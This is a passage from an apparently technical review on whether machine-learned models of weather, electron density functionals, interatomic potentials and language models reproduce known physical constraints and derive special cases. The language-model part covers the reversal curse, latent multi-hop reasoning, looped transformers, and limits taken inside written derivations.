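When r is very large, the first term vanishes and leaves the geostrophic formula. For example, where the slope would give a geostrophic wind of 40 metres per second over the Netherlands, including the first term gives a wind of 16.5 metres per second at 100 kilometres from the centre, 31.5 at 1,000 and 38.7 at 10,000.

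Here Bris had the opposite fault. Its winds followed the formula too closely, mostly staying within 5 metres per second of it, while the physics-based forecast and the actual weather departed from it by up to 15. Poly was moving and changing, so its winds should not have balanced exactly. Part of the contrast with the earlier result comes from fitting a smooth surface to the pressure first, which removed the noise. Still, a score based only on agreement with the ideal formula would have rated Bris's winds above those of the real storm.

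### Scoring structure against real weather

*ExtremePhysBench* avoids that mistake by comparing forecasts with what happened. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, collected 820 heatwaves, cold spells, heavy rains and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. They calculated 25 physical quantities from each forecast and from ERA5, and turned the error E in each quantity into a score:

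q = 100 exp[−(E/S)²]

S is a fixed scale for that quantity. A perfect match scores 100, and an error equal to S scores about 37. The researchers tested six learned models and GFS, the physics-based model of the US weather service.

| Model | Overall | Geostrophic flow, heatwaves | Geostrophic flow, cyclones | Hydrostatic structure, cold spells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FengWu | 46.03 | 60.01 | 57.87 | 11.95 |
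| Aurora | 42.59 | 47.42 | 59.91 | 12.26 |
| GraphCast | 42.42 | 49.56 | 61.83 | 9.16 |
| Pangu-Weather | 42.05 | 56.30 | 58.86 | 8.33 |
| SFNO | 37.96 | 45.87 | 61.21 | 5.79 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 35.51 | 47.27 | 57.62 | 5.72 |
| GFS | 26.82 | 38.39 | 39.26 | 3.51 |

Hydrostatic structure relates the thickness of a layer of air to its temperature. Warm air takes up more room, so the layer between two pressure levels should be thicker where it is warmer. All seven models scored poorly on this measure in cold spells.

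GFS came last even though it solves the equations of motion. A forecast can obey those equations and still put a storm in the wrong place, which lowers its score. The comparison also favoured the learned models, because they started from ERA5 and GFS did not. When Wang and colleagues compared GFS with its own estimates of the actual weather, its overall score rose only to 30.33.

For geostrophic flow, the benchmark calculates the geostrophic wind from the forecast's pressure surfaces and compares it with the same calculation from ERA5. It doesn't compare this result with the wind the model predicted, so the score doesn't show whether the forecast's wind and pressure agree. A model with Bris's fault could still lose points for the noisy slopes of its pressure surfaces.

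The physical scores mostly rank the models in the same order as ordinary forecast errors do, with a correlation of 0.89, but they add information in individual cases. For Tropical Cyclone Meari, Pangu and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 ordinary error measures, but their physical scores were 9.5 points apart.

### The unknown law of electrons

In weather, physicists know the general equations and ask whether a model has learned their consequences. In one case from chemistry, scientists know some consequences of the general law but not the law itself.

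A molecule's stability and reactions depend largely on the energy of its electrons. Schrödinger's equation gives this energy, but the computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Density functional theory instead calculates the energy from the electron density, which is the number of electrons per unit volume at each point. A functional is a rule that turns a whole function, such as this density, into a single number.

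The exchange-correlation energy is the part of the energy that accounts for the quantum effects by which electrons avoid one another. In principle, a single functional gives this energy for every molecule and material. Nobody knows its exact form, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations.

Theorists have nevertheless proved several facts about the functional, which are called its exact constraints. For example, the exchange-correlation energy cannot fall below the Lieb–Oxford bound. For two molecules that are very far apart, this energy must equal the sum of its values for each molecule alone. The kinetic correlation energy, which is the extra energy of motion electrons have because they move to avoid one another, must be positive.

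Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, describe Skala, a functional that Microsoft researchers trained on energies from more exact and much more expensive calculations. Its formula is

E = −¾(6/π)^(1/3) ∫ (ρ↑^(4/3) + ρ↓^(4/3)) w dr

The symbols ρ↑ and ρ↓ stand for the densities of spin-up and spin-down electrons. A neural network computes the factor w at each point, and w always lies between 0 and 2 by design.

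This design guarantees some constraints whatever the network learns. Since w can't exceed 2, the energy can't fall below the Lieb–Oxford bound. The power 4/3 also makes the energy respond correctly to extreme compression. Squeezing a cloud of electrons to half its width makes it 8 times as dense, so ρ^(4/3) becomes 16 times as large. The volume shrinks to an eighth, so the integral without w doubles. Theory requires that the energy not keep growing faster than the compression, and limiting w to 2 ensures this.

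### A constraint that emerged from training

Nothing in Skala's formula makes the kinetic correlation energy positive. Nor did the researchers train the network on that quantity. But one can calculate it from any exchange-correlation functional by squeezing the density slightly. Let E(γ) be the exchange-correlation energy after squeezing the electrons by a factor γ, so that γ = 2 halves the width of the cloud. Then the kinetic correlation energy is

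T = dE/dγ − E, evaluated at γ = 1

The exchange part of the energy is proportional to γ, so it cancels and only correlation remains. T is a demanding test because it depends on how the energy changes with the density, and a functional can give accurate energies for real molecules without getting this rate of change right.

Luise and colleagues calculated T for several atoms using two versions of Skala. One had learned only from atomisation energies, the energies needed to split molecules into separate atoms, and it largely violated the constraint. The other had learned from about 400,000 energy differences of many kinds, including those for reactions, distorted molecules and the removal of electrons from atoms. Its values were positive for all the tested atoms and close to independent reference values for hydrogen, helium, neon and argon.

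This is an example of a known property that appeared without anyone building it in. The cause is less certain, because the larger training set was also more varied and included the total energies of atoms up to argon. Atomisation energies can't supply that information, because they are differences between the energy of a molecule and the energies of its atoms, so an error that is the same in both cancels out. The second version was therefore probably trained on the tested atoms, although its training data did not include their kinetic correlation energies.

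Luise and colleagues caution that Skala runs in a version of density functional theory that can move some energy between the kinetic part and the exchange-correlation part. Skala's value of T therefore doesn't have to match the exact one. This makes the close agreement more surprising, but it also means that a negative value would not strictly have broken a law.

### The right energy for the wrong reason

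A related problem is that training a functional on energies can leave small errors in the electron density or make them worse. The functional determines the density as well as the energy, and the computer adjusts the density until the total energy is as low as possible. Near this minimum, energy changes very little with density, just as the ground is nearly level at the bottom of a valley. If one density is ten times closer to the correct one than another, its energy error from this source is about a hundred times smaller. Small errors in the density therefore have little effect on the energies used in training.

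Chen, Truhlar and He (2026), in *Density Constraints Overcome the Energy–Density Trade-Off in Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, tested this with small neural networks that correct two established functionals, PBE and SCAN. One version of each network learned from six energies, and another learned from the same energies plus 11 accurate densities. The researchers measured errors in the atomisation energies of 103 molecules, in kilocalories per mole, and in the densities of 98 molecules, in thousandths of an atomic unit.

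| Functional | Energy error | Density error |
|---|---|---|
| PBE | 14.6 | 1.8 |
| PBE with network, energies only | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| PBE with network, energies and densities | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| SCAN | 3.7 | 0.64 |
| SCAN with network, energies only | 7.1 | 0.75 |
| SCAN with network, energies and densities | 3.3 | 0.29 |

Training on energies alone made the densities worse with both PBE and SCAN. It improved the energies with PBE, but nearly doubled the energy error on these molecules with SCAN. Adding densities to the training improved both the energies and the densities. The benefit was largest for molecules with bond types missing from training, where the SCAN network's error fell from 9.1 to 2.5.

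Chen and colleagues found a similar benefit on a larger scale, with 1,500 energies instead of six. They refitted MN15, an established functional with dozens of adjustable values, to these energies while limiting its density errors. On other molecules, the new functional's density error was 22 times lower than the original's, and its energies were also more accurate.

Skala shows that a functional can also reach good densities without accurate densities as training targets. In the last stage of training, it learned from energies calculated on densities it had produced itself. Luise and colleagues found that its errors in dipole moments, which measure how unevenly charge is distributed in a molecule, were about 14% lower than those of the best of seven established functionals. Accurate densities are therefore one way to supply the information that a few energies don't provide, and a large and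 varied set of energies may be another.

### Electrons spread evenly

The best-known special case for exchange-correlation functionals is the uniform electron gas, an imaginary material in which electrons and positive charge are both spread evenly through space. Its energy depends only on the density of electrons of each spin, so theorists can calculate it very accurately. With equal numbers of both spins, the exchange energy per electron is proportional to the cube root of the density, so it doubles when the gas is eight times as dense.

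The uniform electron gas would be a real test for a functional trained only on molecules. But Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, included the energy of the gas, at densities spanning 12 powers of ten, in the training data for their CIDER26 functionals. They allowed so little error that the fit is practically exact. This makes the functionals more reliable, but their success on the gas can't show that they derived the limit from anything else.

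The same test is awkward to apply to Skala, because its network passes information between distant points through points located on the atoms, and a uniform gas has no atoms. Abdallah and colleagues criticise this reliance on atomic positions, because the exact functional depends only on the density.

So when a functional satisfies a constraint, it matters where the constraint came from.

| Property | Functional | Source |
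|---|---|---|
| Lieb–Oxford bound | Skala | Built into the formula |
| Exchange energy under compression | CIDER26 | Built into the inputs |
| Energy of the uniform gas | CIDER26 | Supplied as training data |
| Positive kinetic correlation energy | Skala | Learned from other energies |
| Attraction at long range | Skala | Added as a separate formula |
| Attraction at long range | CIDER26SS | Missing |

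CIDER26SS is a version also trained on metals and on molecules attached to metal surfaces. The last row of the table shows how a functional can do well on unfamiliar materials and still fail to reproduce a known limit. Neutral objects that are far apart attract each other weakly, with an energy proportional to 1/r⁶, where r is the distance between them. The inputs of CIDER26SS fade exponentially with distance, eventually much faster than 1/r⁶, so it can't reproduce the correct form however much data it is trained on.

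The functional is accurate at short range. For graphite, a stack of carbon sheets, it predicts a spacing between sheets of 3.33 ångströms, compared with a measured 3.34 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). It predicts a binding energy of 0.042 electronvolts per atom, close to experimental estimates of 0.043 and 0.052. The training data contained no layered materials. For an oxygen molecule resting on a single carbon sheet, however, the functional gives a binding energy of 0.033 electronvolts, while a more exact method gives 0.126. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that this discrepancy is due to the missing long-range attraction.

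Abdallah and colleagues also tested whether the functional could handle a metal missing from its training data. Carbon monoxide sits directly on top of individual atoms on a platinum surface, but standard functionals usually place it in the hollows between atoms. They removed all data on solid platinum, but kept the data on small molecules containing platinum, and retrained the functional. It still predicted the right position and gave a binding energy of 1.22 electronvolts, within the experimental range of 1.20 to 1.28. The functional they started from predicts the hollows, so the correction must have come from training, most likely from the 12 other metals in the data.

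### Two atoms alone

Many simulations of materials use a learned interatomic potential instead of calculating electrons. This model takes the positions of the atoms and returns their energy. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when that atom moves. Developers usually train such potentials on energies and forces from density functional theory, so errors in the functional carry over to the potentials.

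For two atoms with nothing else nearby, the energy depends only on the distance r between them, and theory constrains its shape. The atoms must repel each other strongly when they are very close, and the force must fade to zero when they are far apart. An ordinary pair has its lowest energy at one distance in between. As r increases, the force should therefore switch once from repulsion to attraction, and any further change of direction is suspicious.

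A standard approximation for a pair of argon atoms is

E = D[(R/r)¹² − 2(R/r)⁶]

where R is the distance at the lowest energy, about 3.82 ångströms, and D is the depth of the minimum, about 10.3 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). The force is 12D/r × [(R/r)¹² − (R/r)⁶], which is positive (repulsive) when r is less than R and negative (attractive) when r is greater.

Like Bris's noise, a very small ripple in a learned energy curve can make the force wrong. A ripple with amplitude a that repeats every ångström adds a force of up to 2πa, which can reverse the true attraction once a exceeds the values in the last column.

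| Distance (Å) | True attraction (meV per Å) | Ripple that can reverse it (meV) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.038 | 0.006 |

Chemists usually regard an error of one kilocalorie per mole, or about 43 meV, as good accuracy. A potential can therefore appear excellent when judged by its energy errors and still push distant atoms apart. In a dense solid, much stronger forces from close neighbours would hide this fault, but in a thin gas it could make atoms drift apart when they should attract each other.

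The short-range part of the curve tests a model where it has little training data, because atoms in ordinary materials almost never come very close together. A fitted network may wrongly predict that the energy falls again at very short distances, and simulated atoms that collide hard enough can then stick together unphysically.

As with functionals, a potential can pass a two-atom test because of its design more than its training. Many learned potentials ignore atoms beyond a fixed distance, often 5 or 6 ångströms. This guarantees that the force between two atoms is zero when they are far apart, but it also leaves out the real attraction between them. Developers can also add a known formula for repulsion at short range.

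Calculations on the oxygen molecule show that an energy curve can have the right overall shape and still be wrong in detail. The calculations used functionals, which also give an energy for every distance between the atoms. Any smooth energy curve is close to a parabola near its minimum, so the molecule's small vibrations are like the motion of a weight on a spring. Their frequency indicates how stiff the bond is.

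| Source | Bond length (Å) | Vibration frequency (cm⁻¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 1.2075 | 1580.2 |
| CIDER26SS | 1.2043 | 1606.2 |
| Skala | 1.1885 | 1725.1 |

The stiffness of a bond is proportional to the square of its frequency, so Skala makes the bond about 19% too stiff and CIDER26SS makes it about 3% too stiff. Abdallah and colleagues point out that Skala still gives an accurate energy for breaking the bond. That energy determines the depth of the minimum but not its position or curvature. Oxygen seems to be an unusually bad case for Skala, whose average error in bond lengths was only 0.003 ångströms on one set of small molecules that Luise and colleagues tested.

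The single-minimum rule also stops applying with more atoms. As a carbon sheet approaches a nickel surface, CIDER26SS predicts two energy minima, one at 2.13 ångströms and a shallower one at 3.3 ångströms. The more exact method behind its training data for metals also gives two minima, so a test that allowed only one would reject the right answer.

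## What facts and rules stored in a language model's weights let it conclude

Models of orbits, weather and molecules learn from numbers, but a language model can also learn a general rule from a sentence that states it, such as "all birds have feathers". Asking the model whether a kiwi has feathers, and having it answer without written reasoning, is the best test of whether it can apply the rule from its weights alone. If it reasons in writing first, it can write down the rule and then read it from the text.

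### Applying a universal statement

A model's training data probably states that kiwis have feathers, so a fair test needs rules that the data can't contain. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, used rules written in nonsense words. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight Google model from 2024, on 69 pairs of premises. One pair stated that all glon are yomp and that all troff are glon, which together imply that all troff are yomp. The researchers then named two of the terms, such as yomp and troff, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to six statements about them, using "all", "some" or "no" with the terms in either order. They also tested the model without fine-tuning by putting the premises in its prompt.

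The fine-tuned model did better than chance, but much worse than the model with the premises in its prompt. Fine-tuning may have worked partly through word association. After training on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z", a model may produce "all X include Z" because it associates the words with each other. Word association gives wrong answers for most other kinds of premises. For example, it could lead a model from "some cats are pets" and "some pets are dogs" to the false conclusion "some cats are dogs".

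A larger test used a hierarchy of 110 categories copied from real animals and objects, but with invented words throughout. Dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". The training data were 2,200 short articles that contained every fact needed for the test. For example, the model had to conclude that gruds are rony from the facts that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony. Again, the model did better with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

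The strictest questions concerned categories for which the training data gave only the parent category, such as a kiwi described only as a bird. These questions remained very hard, and putting the documents in the prompt hardly helped. The models may have been unable to apply the rule, whether it was in their weights or in the prompt. However, some prompts may have lacked the necessary fact, because on their largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues included only a random eighth of the documents.

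The researchers had a model write out inferences from the training documents, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Scores rose, often above those achieved with the documents in the prompt. This is useful in practice, but it weakens the test because some of the special cases are now in the training data, so a correct answer no longer shows that the model worked it out from the rule.

### Facts that work in one direction

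If Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, then the director of *A Journey Through Time* is Daphne Barrington. This inference is trivial for a person, but in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts of this kind and found that the model could not make it. In one run, the smallest version learned from sentences that put the description before the name. It then gave the right name for 99.9% of the descriptions but never the right description for a name. When the prompt contained the statement, four sizes of GPT-3 reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time.

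The usual explanation starts from how these models learn. A model that predicts the next token treats the probability of a text as a product, with each token depending only on the ones before it. For the sentence "A is B", this gives

P(A, B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Training on a sentence that puts A before B raises P(B | A), the probability of B after A. Answering the reversed question requires P(A | B), which this training does not directly change. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes this point and examines models that learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, which have less trouble with reversed questions.

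In principle, a model trained on a sentence that gives a name (A) and then a description (B) has stored what it needs to get from the description back to the name, because P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A)/P(B). But to use this formula, the model would have to try every name it has learned and check which one makes the description most likely. Next-token training on the original sentence doesn't train it to do this search.

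Lampinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model scored close to 0% when choosing among four names, where guessing would have given 25%. Whatever the question, it always chose names that had followed a description in the training data. Fine-tuning had therefore biased the model toward the wrong names as well as failing to teach it the right ones. With the whole training set in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect.

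Models seem to have the most trouble reversing isolated facts. In the nonsense hierarchy, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts give a model another way to reach them. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned that eagles have wings, which links eagles to birds in the direction that the test requires.

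Researchers have since found training methods that make reversal work. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that adding a special kind of training example, the "identity bridge", lets even a one-layer transformer reverse facts. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of fill-in-the-blank training on four sets of reversal questions. Reversal worked only if training had required the model to predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Linear probes and distances between activations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. If that is right, a model trained this way has learned both "A is B" and "B is A" rather than deriving the second from the first.

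### Structure that no sentence states

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a fact that none of its training sentences states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned language models on distances between well-known cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. In another experiment, models trained on individual pairs of x and f(x) could state the definition of f. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures.

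A model can identify Paris from a list of distances but can't reverse a simple sentence, possibly because training favours more compact solutions, as it favoured rules over tables in modular addition. Linking the code number to Paris reduces the error on every distance at once and lets the model use everything it has already learned about Paris. To fit a sentence about Daphne Barrington, the model only has to learn that one phrase follows another. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such results may be connected to the partial success in their hierarchy, although they found that models used facts in the prompt much more reliably than facts learned in training.

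### How a single pass combines two facts

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model first has to identify the state as Texas, which the question doesn't mention. Researchers call this intermediate answer the bridge.

In a successful single pass, the lower layers look up the state that contains Dallas, and Texas appears in the activations at the point where the question mentions Dallas. Attention carries this result to a later position, where further layers combine it with "capital" and look up Austin. The last layers convert that into the output word "Austin".

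An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once, so after it identifies Texas in one layer, it can use the fact that Austin is the capital only if that fact is available in a later layer. If each fact were stored in one randomly chosen layer, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, three facts a sixth of the time, and four facts 1/24 of the time. Real models may store a fact in several layers, which improves the odds, but longer chains should still be much harder.

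Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and 273,600 questions that each combined two facts. They left 5% of the facts out of all the questions. After long training, the transformer answered new combinations of the other 95% perfectly. It could eventually handle questions whose first step was a left-out fact, like "Dallas is in Texas", but it stayed near chance when the left-out fact was the second step, like "the capital of Texas is Austin".

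The transformer failed some questions that combined two facts because its upper layers had never learned to look up the facts themselves. When the question is simply "What is the capital of Texas?", the lower layers find Austin, and the upper layers only have to turn it into output. Zhang and colleagues found that a fixed linear formula could predict the final activations from those of the fifth layer almost perfectly for such questions, but much less well for questions that combined two facts. When they trained only the upper layers on the missing facts, presented as activations instead of words, the transformer got much better at the combinations it had failed.

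### Saying a fact and using it

Facts learned in fine-tuning are especially hard for models to combine. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) examines why three open models with seven or eight billion weights often failed to combine newly learned facts with older ones. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that an invented person, Lena Hart, is now a citizen of Japan. The model can then state her country, but when asked for its head of state, it often names the leader of her old country. The models recalled 97 to 100% of such new facts and 86 to 91% of the older facts when asked directly, but they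 correctly answered only 30% of the questions that combined the two. Before fine-tuning, they had correctly answered 51 to 54% of the same questions with the original facts.

When a model needs the head of state, its middle layers read the country from the activations at the end of "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". Shi compared these activations, h, with the activations e that the original model produced for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". The distance between them was

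‖h − e‖²/‖e‖²

which is 0 if they are identical. In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B where the model finishes reading the country, the typical distance was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.79 after it. So fine-tuning had taught the model to say "Japan" without making the phrase about Lena Hart look like Japan to the layers that needed it.

An intervention supports this explanation. Shi replaced the activations for the country with those for the correct new country and changed nothing else. On one form of the questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, while inserting activations for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The fine-tuned models could therefore still do the remaining step.

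Shi then added the distance to the training error, so that fine-tuning also had to make h resemble e. Accuracy on the combined questions rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than for the models' original facts, although the training contained no questions that combined facts. But the method also made Qwen2.5 lose about a third of its correct answers about the same relation for other subjects. Plain fine-tuning made it lose more than half of them.

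### Learning from combinations

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found no sign that small models could learn to combine facts in general from enough examples. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, with attributes such as a birthday, an employer and a friend, and used them to train models based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI design, from scratch. The models answered about 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of questions such as "When was X's friend born?"

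The researchers then added texts that combined facts about some of the people. After fine-tuning on questions about three quarters of this group, the best GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-fact questions about the remaining quarter, and a model with a more modern design reached 78%. For people who never appeared in a combined text, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine versions of the experiment.

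Forgetting can't explain the failure. In the version with the best results, the model correctly answered 82% of single-fact questions about the people missing from the combined texts. If it had recalled each fact with that probability and always combined the two correctly, it would have got about 67% of the two-fact questions right.

Accuracy also depended on whether the texts named the friend. Training on texts that always named the friend led to an accuracy of only 2% when those texts were used alone. Texts that gave the friend's details but not the name led to 54 or 71%, depending on the format. But these texts came close to stating the answers, so some of the success may be recall. Accuracy on questions that needed three facts stayed at 1 or 2%, even for the people in the combined texts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people instead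 of a reusable way of combining facts.

### Running the same layers again

If the problem is that a fact is stored too low in the network, one remedy is a looped transformer, which sends its activations back through the same layers. On the second pass, the lower layers can look up the capital of Texas much as they would if the question had named the state.

Zhang and colleagues looped a block of four layers twice. When a fact like "the capital of Texas is Austin" had never appeared in a combination, accuracy rose from near chance to 97%. When neither fact had appeared in one, accuracy was 84%. On sentences made from real facts, accuracy was 79% and 66%, respectively.

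Zhang and Chen (2026) used a harder test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They trained models on all the facts about two separate groups of 500 entities, but included sentences that combined facts for only one group. The test required combining facts about the other group. An ordinary transformer, a plain looped transformer and an earlier design with a similar purpose never got more than 1.2% right.

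The plain loop may have failed here, despite the earlier result, because the two experiments gave the models very different amounts of help. Zhang and colleagues used about seven combinations for every fact that appeared in them, whereas Zhang and Chen's standard setup used two. Zhang and Chen note that a looped model can succeed with many more combinations per fact. Zhang and colleagues also held back individual facts, so nearly every entity still served as a bridge in other combinations, while none of the entities in Zhang and Chen's test had done so.

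Zhang and Chen's own designs, which they call Baton, pass on the bridge more explicitly. At the end of the first pass, the model has a probability q(v) for every token v. Baton uses these to average the lists of numbers W(v) with which the tokens enter the network:

Σ q(v) W(v)

If nearly all the probability is on Texas, the second pass receives almost exactly the same input as if the text contained the word "Texas". When training measured error only on the final answers, two of the three Baton designs reached 98 to 100% on the test group and stayed above 95%.

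But the results were much worse when the models were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are. One of the two previously successful designs failed completely. In a sentence like "Dallas's state's capital is Austin", the position just before "capital" had to hold Texas for the second pass, but training also required it to predict the word "capital". When Zhang and Chen removed only this requirement from sentences that combined facts, accuracy peaked at 81 to 98% before declining.

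The other successful design avoids this conflict by computing Texas separately. Its accuracy averaged 78% at its peak but then fell, ending between 14% and 86% in six runs. It could still recall both facts throughout the decline, but its lookup of the second fact from the bridge deteriorated. A mechanism that derives the right answers can thus appear during training and then fade, even though the facts it needs remain.

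### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Larger models do better than these small ones, but they still combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt than when they must recall them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six real facts from the database Wikidata and tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning switched off. To test how well a model combines facts from memory, they used only chains for which it had correctly answered a separate question about each fact. To test how well it combines facts from the prompt, they replaced all the names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations.

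When the facts were in the prompt, every model got all the two-fact chains and at least 94% of the three-fact chains right. From memory, the models got 37 to 64% of the two-fact chains right, and at most 12% of chains with four or more facts. On six-fact chains, they got 4 to 29% right from the prompt alone, 2 to 6% from memory alone, and 36 to 71% from a prompt with the real names.

The need for facts to be in the right order helps explain the difference. Attention can read a sentence in the prompt from many layers, so the model can use a fact stated there at any of those layers, but it can use a fact stored in its weights only at the layers where training put it.

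However, models can fail to draw conclusions even from facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues also gave models a list of connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models could name a neighbour of a given point at least 99% of the time, but a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time. Finding a point exactly two connections away is harder than following a chain, because the model must also rule out points with a direct connection.

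Models also need a lot of training before they can make even the simplest two-step inference. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained dozens of models with up to eight billion weights, most of them on a trillion tokens. Each test prompt contained three people's birth years and statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to complete a sentence with the birth year of one of these others. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. Smaller models scored close to chance, although they could repeat a directly stated birth year almost perfectly.

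These models had received only their initial training on general text, without the later training that commercial models receive. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested had much more training, which probably explains why they handled two facts in a prompt easily.

### The strongest single-pass results

High scores on questions about real facts can be misleading. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*: which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? A model could guess the answer, the United States, because the actress and the country often appear in the same texts. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

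*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) avoided most such shortcuts by linking facts through numbers. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, but few texts would mention Tesla and radon together. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. With four steps, every model was at or near chance.

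Gemini's scores depended on adding meaningless text after the question, namely the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this text, it scored 46% and 18%. The extra tokens don't add layers, so they can't increase the maximum number of lookups the network can chain together. They may help by giving it more token positions at which to attempt each lookup.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went further in a test by Subramani, who wrote 24 questions and told the model to answer at once. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One group of questions involved a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version identified the capital differently.

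| Description of the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Finding the inventor, counting the letters and finding the element are three steps, and each further description adds another. Accuracy falls with every step, as expected if the model has to look up each fact in turn. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The test was informal and repeated each of a few questions 20 or 50 times, so the percentages are precise for those questions but weaker evidence about others.

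*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup task with chains of up to ten steps, while GPT-5.5 got 63%. That task probably supplies its facts in the prompt. If so, the contrast with Subramani's questions is the one Detkov and colleagues found, but at a much higher level of performance.

Looping could explain why Astra is so much better. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes a small open model that sends its activations through the same 22 layers twice, so any fact it has stored becomes available a second time. According to press reports, Astra also uses loops, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist has said only that the longest chain of calculations in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani still thinks looping may account for the improvement. Raschka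 thinks Astra probably uses loops, but attributes its overall quality mainly to better training methods and data.

Training data could also matter because famous people, cities and elements appear together in many combinations on the internet, whereas half of Karmim and colleagues' findings concern people who never appeared in any combination. They leave open whether ordinary text provides enough combinations to have the same effect as their artificial ones. One could test this by fine-tuning a model like Astra on new facts about invented people and asking it to combine them. If it did as well as it does with Belgrade and the Danube, its ability would not depend on earlier training that combined the same entities.

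## Deriving special cases in written reasoning

When a language model writes down an intermediate result, it becomes part of the text and enters the network again at the first layer. Writing "Texas" therefore helps with the Dallas question in the same way that looping does, by letting the model use every layer again.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe written reasoning as one operation repeated many times. The network produces a token from the text so far, appends it, and runs again on the longer text. A 32-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore apply up to 32,000 layers one after another, so a derivation can have many more sequential steps than the network has layers.

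However, errors also become input to later steps. If a model gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes, the whole derivation is right only 67% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, this rises to 98%.

### From air resistance to free fall

Suppose that a model has to derive the formula for free fall, h = ½gt², from a law that includes air resistance. If resistance is proportional to speed, an object of mass m obeys

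m dv/dt = mg − kv

where k is the strength of the resistance. For an object that starts from rest, the model might first solve this for the speed and then add up the speed over time to get the distance:

v = (mg/k)(1 − e^(−kt/m))

h = (mg/k)t − (m²g/k²)(1 − e^(−kt/m))

Setting k to zero would mean dividing by zero, so the model has to take a limit. It expands the exponential for small k:

e^(−kt/m) = 1 − kt/m + k²t²/(2m²) − k³t³/(6m³) + …

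When it substitutes this series into h, the terms in 1/k cancel, which leaves

h = ½gt² − gkt³/(6m) + …

As k goes to zero, only ½gt² remains.

A model can easily go wrong by dropping a term. If it ends the series after kt/m because k² seems negligible, it gets h = 0, which means the object never falls. The k² term matters because the formula for h divides it by k².

Taking limits in the wrong order is harder to spot. The object's acceleration is g·e^(−kt/m). If k goes to zero first, the acceleration is g, however long the fall lasts. If t goes to infinity first, the object reaches its top speed, so the acceleration is zero and stays zero as k shrinks. Both calculations are valid, but only the first describes free fall.

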